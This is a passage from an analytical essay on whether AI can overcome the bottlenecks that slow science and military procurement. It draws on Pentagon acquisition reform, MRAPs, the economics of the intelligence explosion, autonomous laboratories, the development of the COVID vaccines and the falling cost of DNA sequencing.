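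GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (June 2026) judged that it was too soon to see tangible results. The reforms match some of GAO's advice, but earlier attempts achieved little. In March 2025, for example, Hegseth told programmes to use a faster route designed for software, but a year later only three of the programmes in GAO's annual review reported using it.

The Pentagon is also losing the people who would have to carry out the reforms. In the first half of 2025 it approved more than 48,000 employees, or 6.3 per cent of its workforce, for a scheme that paid them to resign. Of 48 weapons programmes that GAO asked about staffing, 40 reported problems such as cuts or difficulty hiring. One programme said that a recruit from outside the government needs eight months to a year to be hired, get a security clearance and learn enough to be useful. AI could do some of the staff's work, but someone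 with legal authority still has to sign the contracts.

The Navy's new landing ship will test whether looser rules help. After years of delay, the Navy reduced its requirements for the first ships and chose an existing Dutch design. It plans to hire a private manager to choose and supervise the shipyards, and that manager doesn't have to follow government purchasing rules. This could save time, but the Navy has never bought a warship this way, and its officials worry about how well they can oversee the work.

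### Armoured trucks within a year

The Pentagon can move quickly when its leaders insist. In February 2005, American marines in Iraq urgently asked for 1,169 mine-resistant vehicles, known as MRAPs. Roadside bombs were killing troops in vehicles with flat undersides, and engineers in southern Africa had shown decades earlier that a V-shaped hull deflects much of a blast. But officials took well over a year to act on the request, and even then they ordered few vehicles.

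In May 2007 the defence secretary, Robert Gates, made MRAPs the Pentagon's top purchasing priority. By the end of that year factories were making more than 1,000 a month, and by mid-2009 the Pentagon had received about 16,000. GAO later attributed the speed to several choices:

- Officials kept the requirements to a minimum and used only proven technology.
- They gave contracts to nine companies and ordered more from those whose vehicles did well in tests.
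- They tested, built and delivered vehicles at the same time instead of one after another.
- Congress provided the money quickly, and the programme got priority for scarce materials such as armour steel.

The change came from one person with enough authority who wanted the vehicles urgently and could get other people to cooperate. The design hardly had to improve. Even a brilliant AI adviser recommending the vehicles in 2005 would have been repeating advice the marines had already given.

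The speed had drawbacks. Different companies' vehicles needed different spare parts, and some were too heavy for Afghanistan's roads. The economists Chris Rohlfs and Ryan Sullivan argued in 2012 that MRAPs protected troops no better than medium-armoured vehicles that cost about a third as much. The Pentagon disputed this.

Ukraine has gone further with small drones, and says it made about 2.2 million of them in 2024. The government removed import duties on parts, allowed manufacturers larger profits and bought from hundreds of small firms. Soldiers tell the makers what failed, and a new version can reach the front within weeks. This approach suits drones because each one costs a few hundred dollars, so a failed test loses little money and another can follow the same day. Nuclear missiles can't be developed this way. Ukraine's experience also shows how much a war can change what officials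 are willing to approve.

### Who is rewarded for a faster programme?

Dominic Cummings directed the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union and later became the prime minister's chief adviser. In *On the referendum #31* (2019), he argues that the managers of the Manhattan Project, the first long-range missiles and the Apollo programme worked out how to run huge projects more than half a century ago, and that governments then "unlearned" the lessons. In his account, senior British officials face no penalty for failure and get no reward for running something well, so they concentrate on showing that they followed the process.

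Cummings's more recent example is Project Maven, which the Pentagon set up in 2017 to analyse video from drones. It began with a team of six who were not AI experts. They brought in specialists from outside the usual defence companies, let military analysts try early versions, and had software in use after just over six months. Cummings concludes that the Pentagon found its own bureaucracy a bigger obstacle than the technology.

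Cummings blames both ignorance and incentives, and AI would help more with the first. If ministers have never heard of these methods, a good adviser could tell them, and an AI could do that cheaply. But better advice won't change much where officials already know what to do and gain nothing by doing it.

The American evidence suggests that incentives are a large part of the problem. GAO has made hundreds of recommendations on weapons buying, and the Pentagon agreed with many of them but hasn't put many into practice. GAO argues that the Pentagon tends to measure success by money spent rather than weapons delivered, and that programmes hurry to sign large contracts to avoid losing their budget.

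Suppose a manager has $500 million to award and her engineers want another six months to finish the design. If she waits, another programme may get the money. If she signs the contract now, she can report progress, and any problems with the design may not appear until she has moved to another job. So she may make the wrong decision for the country even if she understands the engineering perfectly. The Navy was in a similar position when it committed more than $3.4 billion to six Constellation frigates before finishing the basic and functional design.

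Contractors' incentives can be just as odd. The Pentagon paid the makers of the F-35 fighter hundreds of millions of dollars in fees meant to encourage on-time delivery, but the terms let a contractor deliver a plane up to 60 days late and still earn part of the fee.

Cummings's examples are all successes, so we can't tell from them how often the same methods fail. The Manhattan Project and Apollo also had enormous budgets and the president's support, which most programmes will never have. The original Minuteman is a fairer comparison with Sentinel. The Air Force got approval for it in 1958 and had the first missiles on alert in 1962, far faster than Sentinel, but the country was frightened of the Soviet Union and accepted more risk. Several Atlas missiles, which the Air Force had rushed into service a few years earlier, exploded in their silos during exercises.

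Procurement rules are also slow because officials have abused faster procedures. In the early 2000s the US Air Force tried to lease tanker aircraft from Boeing for more than $20 billion without a normal competition. Darleen Druyun, the official negotiating the deal, was discussing a job at Boeing at the same time. She went to prison and the deal collapsed. The attempted shortcut helped to delay the new tankers by years. The Air Force didn't sign a contract for them until 2011, though the successful protest in 2008 was also partly responsible.

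Emergency purchasing carries the same risk. When Britain set aside normal competition to buy protective equipment in 2020, it lost about three-quarters of the £12 billion it spent in the first year to inflated prices and unsuitable goods, according to a parliamentary committee. In August 2025 Ukraine's anti-corruption agencies accused officials of taking kickbacks of up to 30 per cent on contracts for drones and other equipment.

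Competition, independent audits and bans on conflicts of interest are therefore worth some delay. But GAO mostly criticises other practices, such as fixing requirements years in advance and paying for production before a design is ready. Changing those practices wouldn't make bribery easier. A slow process also doesn't reliably prevent waste. Sentinel had four years of preparation before it was approved for full development in 2020, and the Air Force still hadn't found out that the programme would need new silos.

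## Can more intelligence remove the bottlenecks?

Amodei accepts that slow experiments, missing data and cautious officials would hold back even a country of geniuses at first. But he expects that over time intelligence "increasingly routes around" such limits, by finding new methods and helping to change the rules. His critics think intelligence can't remove many of these limits, because reasoning can't supply missing measurements or official permission.

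Amdahl's law takes the length of the slow steps as given, so it can't show whether more intelligence could shorten them. In *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, the engineer Karthik Duraisamy guesses that AI could help with about 30 per cent of what slows down commercial aviation. The rest includes flight tests, certification, new factories and the cost of replacing fleets. That limits the speed-up to about 1.4 times, and he rules out anything close to tenfold. But he allows that a breakthrough might produce tools that ease the physical bottlenecks in ways nobody has imagined.

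A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* thinks even Amodei accepts bottlenecks too readily, because nobody can confidently rule out a way around them. We can't be sure there is one either, so it is more useful to look at how people got past similar limits before and how long they took.

### A century of progress in a decade

The philosopher William MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), make a detailed case for the optimists. They think AI will probably produce a hundred years' worth of technological progress in less than ten, starting soon after AI systems can do as much research as all human researchers combined. To work out how much research effort this would take, they use a standard equation from the economics of growth:

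growth rate of technology = α × S^0.75 / A^2.4

S is research effort, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. The 0.75 accounts for duplicated work, so 100 times as many researchers make progress only about 30 times as fast. The 2.4 accounts for ideas getting harder to find, so once technology has doubled, the same effort improves it only about a fifth as fast.

Research effort now grows by about 4 per cent a year, which in this model keeps technology growing at 1.25 per cent. To make that ten times faster for a decade:

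1. Effort has to jump about 21.5-fold at once, because 21.5^0.75 is 10.
2. It then has to grow by 40 per cent a year, since ideas now get harder to find ten times as quickly. Over ten years that multiplies it by about 29.
3. Together, the two increases come to roughly 620-fold.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect far more than that. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold in a decade. (Their text also gives this figure as ten billion, but fivefold growth for ten years comes to about ten million.) Their aggressive scenario reaches hundred trillion-fold growth.

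All of this counts only thinking. To allow for experiments and equipment, they raise the requirement to 10,000-fold, which still leaves plenty to spare. In a footnote, they give thinking a weight of 70 per cent in research and physical inputs 30 per cent, based on how American research budgets divide between labour and other costs. If the physical inputs never grow, that formula requires about 7,400 times as much thinking, so 10,000 is a reasonable round number.

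But the formula assumes that enough thinking can make up for any shortage of equipment. In Jones's terms, it sets theta at 0, which puts no ceiling on the gains from thinking. With the same weights and his usual theta of −1, unlimited thinking would raise research effort at most 3.3-fold if the physical inputs stayed the same, or about 11-fold if laboratories could move all the money they saved on thinking into equipment and technicians. For a 600-fold rise, the physical inputs would also have to grow about 180-fold. The forecast therefore depends much more on theta than on whether AI research effort grows by a factor of millions or trillions.

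In another footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a related problem, which they credit to the economist Phil Trammell. Suppose AI researchers start with the work that is easiest to divide among them, so that each further tenfold increase in their number adds only a fixed amount to the growth rate. Ten million times as much effort would still speed up progress slightly more than tenfold, as long as ideas didn't get harder to find. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that the case "no longer seems clear" once ideas do get harder to find.

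### Getting more out of each experiment

They have several replies to the objection that experiments are slow. One is that overall progress is an average across fields, so a century's worth could arrive in a decade with no progress in medicine or particle physics, if mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy parts of biology advanced enough. The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't help anyone waiting for a cancer drug, and Baumol's example shows why slow sectors matter more to people's lives than a simple average suggests.

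Their reply about experiments is more convincing. If only laboratory time were scarce, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of thought to choosing the best experiments and studying the results. The chemist with 10,000 compounds and a three-month test saved more than 1,200 years this way. AI researchers could also reanalyze old data and, in some fields, replace experiments with simulations.

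They also expect investors to pay for more experiments, run by people at first and by robots later. Suppose a robot costs $100,000 and can do the job of a worker who earns $50,000 a year. The robot can work almost around the clock, about five times as many hours as the person, so its work is worth $250,000 a year. After $25,000 in running costs, it pays for itself in less than six months, and the owner can buy another.

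The calculation assumes that the robot does the job as well as the worker and that wages stay the same as robots spread. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the dexterity of today's general-purpose robots to that of an extremely drunk person, but they think AI will fix this because controlling a robot is largely a software problem. If they are right, the physical inputs could grow very quickly too. Otherwise, the limit stays low for as long as people have to do the physical work.

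### More papers without more progress

Narayanan and Kapoor, in *Could AI slow science?* (2025), argue that producing more research doesn't necessarily speed up science. The number of papers published each year rose about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress, by the measures they consider, held steady or slowed. They compare using AI to produce more papers to adding lanes to a road when a toll booth is causing the queue.

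Narayanan and Kapoor admit that progress is hard to measure. In 1970, about 90 per cent of the discoveries that won Nobel Prizes were less than 20 years old, but by 2015 only about half were. Great discoveries may have become rarer, or the committees may be taking longer to recognise them. Another measure counts a paper as disruptive if later papers cite it without citing its sources, but AlphaFold isn't disruptive by that standard. Narayanan and Kapoor are confident that progress has slowed relative to the effort going into it, but less sure that it has slowed overall.

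They suspect that the number of papers is part of the cause. Scientists can read only so much, so as the number grows they concentrate on the papers everybody already cites and overlook unusual ideas. Universities reward people for publishing often, which favours safe projects. AI could make both problems worse. In 2026 Qianyue Hao and colleagues reported in *Nature* that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, while the range of topics studied shrank by about 5 per cent. The difference in output may partly reflect who chose to use AI.

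A very good problem-solver can even drive other people out of a field. Narayanan and Kapoor describe how the mathematician William Thurston proved many of the main theorems about foliations, a way of dividing a space into layers. Other mathematicians then advised students to avoid the subject because he was "cleaning it out". Thurston thought plenty of interesting questions remained, and that neighbouring areas would have advanced faster if people had stayed.

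MacAskill and Moorhouse's equation includes the same slowdown, because its 2.4 comes from Bloom and colleagues' data on falling research productivity. The two sides disagree about the cause. A vast increase in effort can overcome the slowdown if ideas are simply getting harder to find, but more effort of the same kind will make it worse if the problem is too many papers. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that difficulty explains much, because new tools keep opening up fields with easy questions. Nobody has cleanly separated the two explanations.

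But the bottleneck Narayanan and Kapoor describe is largely a shortage of human attention, and an AI could read every paper in a field and judge an unknown author's idea on its merits. They accept that AI could help find errors in research, but think journals and funders would have to reward people for using it that way. One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum objects that their essay is about the language models of mid-2025, while Amodei and others are forecasting something far more capable. The objection is fair, but universities that count papers would probably keep counting them however good the models became.

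### What reasoning can't supply

DeBardeleben, who works at Los Alamos National Laboratory, assumes that AI is better, faster and cheaper than people at nearly all scientific work that can be done on a computer. He argues that the scarce things would then be good choices about what to study, access to the physical world, evidence strong enough to support a claim, and institutions that can take responsibility for acting on it. He calls this change the "scarcity inversion".

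In his example, AI agents propose 10,000 materials that might survive an extreme environment, and simulations narrow them to 40. The programme picks six to make, but the instruments have time to measure only two. If the agents had proposed a million materials, the programme would still have measured two.

DeBardeleben acknowledges that choosing what to study and checking the results both take reasoning, so AI can improve the analysis involved. He says the remaining limit is whatever inference can't supply. A model can't use a measurement that nobody has made, and authority has to come from an institution. A person who misuses authority may lose her job or reputation, but today's AI agents have neither to lose, so a person or institution has to answer for what they do.

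This is a good answer, but it shortens his list. If AI does most of the choosing and checking, measurement and authority are the main things that stay scarce. Choosing measurements well is worth more when they are scarce. The programme could learn more from two materials picked by an excellent judge than from 20 picked by a poor one. DeBardeleben's conclusion also suits his employer, since it implies that national laboratories with rare instruments and secret data will remain important.

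Some evidence suggests that thinking without new data runs into diminishing returns. Subhadeep Pal and colleagues ran an AI system that links scientific concepts for up to 2,000 rounds. After a few hundred rounds, the new concepts stopped getting further from the starting point, although the system kept finding new connections among them. DeBardeleben suggests that an experiment or a fresh starting point may be more useful at that stage than another round.

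### A laboratory that GPT-5 directed

If measurements are the bottleneck, robots could make more of them. *Infrastructure First* (2026) reports that a chemist working by hand rarely runs more than about ten organic reactions a day, while one automated system can make up to 6,048 thin films. These are different tasks, so the ratio doesn't measure a speed-up, but it shows why people have high hopes for automated laboratories.

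OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to a laboratory of this kind to find a cheaper recipe for cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a mixture of cell contents instead of in living cells. GPT-5 chose the mixtures, robots prepared and measured them, and GPT-5 used the results to plan the next round. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers protein synthesis cost* reports that the system tested more than 36,000 mixtures over six rounds. After GPT-5 got access to a computer, a web browser and relevant papers, it took three rounds to beat the best previous result.

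The cost fell by 40 per cent and each litre of mixture yielded 27 per cent more protein, according to the two companies' paper, *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. R&D World reports that the work took six months and brought the cost down to $422 a gram, which implies an earlier cost of about $700.

At ten a day, one person would need about ten years to test 36,000 mixtures. The robots ran six rounds in six months, or one a month. Each round was very large but not especially quick, which suits a problem where thousands of mixtures can go into the same round. A project that needed 30 rounds, each depending on the last, would take two and a half years at that pace.

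The result also doesn't show how much GPT-5's judgement contributed, because a simpler program with the same robots and 36,000 tests might have found a cheaper recipe too. The protein was easy to measure because it was a standard test case that glows green. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* calls the limitations significant. DeBardeleben expects such laboratories to help most where samples, procedures and instruments can be standardised, and much less where scientists depend on fieldwork or one-off observations.

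An earlier system, A-Lab, shows what can go wrong when checking is weak. In 2023, researchers in Berkeley, California, reported that its robots had made 41 new compounds in 17 days, out of 58 attempted. Other chemists re-examined the X-ray data and concluded in 2024 that A-Lab had not discovered any new materials. In January 2026 the original team published a correction that revised its claims about both novelty and success, as *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes. The paper's original title contained the phrase "novel materials", but *JARVIS* (2026), which cites the correction, gives the title with "inorganic materials" instead.

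The robots did mix and heat the powders at the speed claimed. The dispute was over what they had made, and much of it was about how the software interpreted X-ray patterns. This failure partly supports each side. Validation was the bottleneck, as DeBardeleben would expect, but a more capable AI might have read the patterns correctly.

### How COVID-19 vaccines saved about nine years

A new vaccine usually takes around ten years to develop, and the fastest before 2020, for mumps, took about four. Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine took eleven months from design to authorisation in the United States. The usual times in the table are round figures because vaccines vary a lot.

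| Stage | Usual time | Moderna in 2020 | What saved most of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design and laboratory work | 3 years | 9 weeks | Earlier science |
| Phases I and II | 3 years | 19 weeks | Parallel work |
| Phase III | 3 years | 16 weeks to the first results | Money, and a fast-spreading virus |
| Regulatory review | 1 year | 18 days | Changed rules |

By this rough count, earlier science saved almost three of the nine years, faster trials saved more than five, and faster review saved about one. The causes overlap, because money also made the parallel work possible.

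**Earlier science.** Moderna and its government partners settled on a vaccine design within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence. Earlier research made this possible. Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman had shown in 2005 how to alter mRNA so that the body tolerates it. Other scientists had spent years developing the fat droplets that carry it into cells. Work on MERS, a related virus, had shown how to hold the spike protein in the right shape. A faster designer in January 2020 could have saved only a few days, far less than the thinking people had done over the previous 15 years saved.

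**Parallel work.** Moderna began phase III while phase II was still running. It also manufactured doses before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked. Companies normally avoid manufacturing this early because they have to throw the doses away if the vaccine fails.

**Money.** The US government removed most of that risk by giving Moderna about $955 million for development and agreeing to pay $1.5 billion for the first 100 million doses. Money also paid for a trial with 30,000 volunteers. Because the trial was so large and infection was so widespread, it recorded 95 cases in only 16 weeks, 90 of them in the placebo group.

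**Changed rules.** The FDA used its emergency powers instead of requiring a full application. Even so, its advisers did not meet to discuss Pfizer's similar vaccine until almost a month after the company announced its results, as MacAskill and Moorhouse point out. One possible reason is a rule that requires 15 days' public notice of such meetings. If an AI had analysed the data in a minute, the meeting would still have had to wait for the notice period.

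Amodei thinks regulators should arguably have approved the mRNA vaccines in about two months instead of nine. Biology makes that difficult with an ordinary trial. Moderna gave its two doses four weeks apart and counted infections only from two weeks after the second, so volunteers couldn't contribute to the main result for the first six weeks. Approval within two months would have meant relying on weaker evidence, such as antibody levels, or deliberately infecting volunteers. Britain didn't approve its first trial of deliberate infection with the virus until February 2021. Whether to take such risks depends mainly on what society will permit, though better science could reduce them.

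### Cheap DNA sequencing and the next limit

Sequencing a human genome cost about $95 million in 2001 and about $500 in 2022, according to the US National Human Genome Research Institute. It became nearly 200,000 times cheaper, compared with about 1,400 times for a technology whose cost halved every two years over the same period.

Much of the fall in cost came from a new method. Older machines read up to about a hundred DNA fragments at a time. In 1997 Shankar Balasubramanian and David Klenerman, two chemists at Cambridge, thought of fixing huge numbers of fragments to a surface and reading them all at once. A machine using this method adds one glowing chemical letter to every fragment, takes a picture, and repeats. Their company, Solexa, sold its first machine in 2006. As large laboratories switched to machines of this type, the cost of a genome fell from about $7 million in late 2007 to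 about $21,000 in early 2011.

Ingenuity removed this limit, though it took nine years to get from the idea to a product. Then people had to work out what the sequences meant. A typical genome differs from the standard reference in four to five million places, and most of the differences are harmless. In 2010 the geneticist Elaine Mardis warned of a "$1,000 genome" that would need a "$100,000 analysis". A British pilot study published in 2021 sequenced people from 2,183 families with undiagnosed rare diseases and found the cause for only about a quarter of the patients.

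Removing the old limit raised the return to intelligence, because overcoming the new one depended partly on thinking. In 2023 Google DeepMind released AlphaMissense, which predicts whether a change of one amino acid in a protein is harmful. It classified 89 per cent of the 71 million possible changes as either probably harmful or probably harmless, while human experts had classified about 0.1 per cent. Doctors still need evidence from patients or experiments before they rely on such a prediction. Most rare diseases also have no approved treatment, so the lack of one is often the next bottleneck after a diagnosis.

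### Substitute, expand or get permission

People have gotten past these limits by finding a substitute so that they need less of the scarce thing, expanding its supply, or persuading whoever controls it to change the rules. The table also includes some cases from earlier fields.

| Way past the limit | Example | How long it took | What it depended on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute | Reading DNA fragments all at once | 9 years from idea to machine | Ingenuity, then engineering |
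| Substitute | Predicting protein shapes with AlphaFold | About 4 years, after nearly 50 years of collecting data | Measurements, then ingenuity |
| Expand | Trial volunteers and vaccine production in 2020 | Months | Money and organisation |
| Expand | A larger particle collider | About 20 years | Money, politics and construction |
| Permission | Emergency authorisation of Moderna's vaccine | 18 days | Strong results and urgency |
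| Permission | Bone density as a measure in osteoporosis trials | A 12-year effort | Shared data, funding and regulators |

Finding substitutes depends most on intelligence, and Amodei's argument is strongest there. But AlphaFold needed the Protein Data Bank, which opened in 1971. Duraisamy guesses that the data represented 100,000 PhD students' years of work. If an AI had done Google DeepMind's part in a month, people would have had the predictions about four years sooner, and only because the measurements already existed. Where nobody has collected the data, the AI has to start by collecting it, which is slow.

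Expansion depends more on money and building time. AI could help by designing cheaper equipment or, if MacAskill and Moorhouse are right about robots, by doing the building. It could also attract investment by making each experiment more likely to succeed. But better odds don't always attract investment. Companies have avoided osteoporosis drugs even though their phase III trials usually succeed, and the vaccine money came because of a pandemic.

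Permission can be the quickest bottleneck to remove, because changing a rule doesn't require building anything, but it can also be delayed indefinitely. Intelligence helps when officials refuse for lack of evidence, since a better drug or a clearer analysis may change their minds. It helps much less when the obstacle is incentives, as with the marines' armoured trucks. An AI could be very persuasive, but that gives officials a reason to insist on independent evidence, which would take time to collect.
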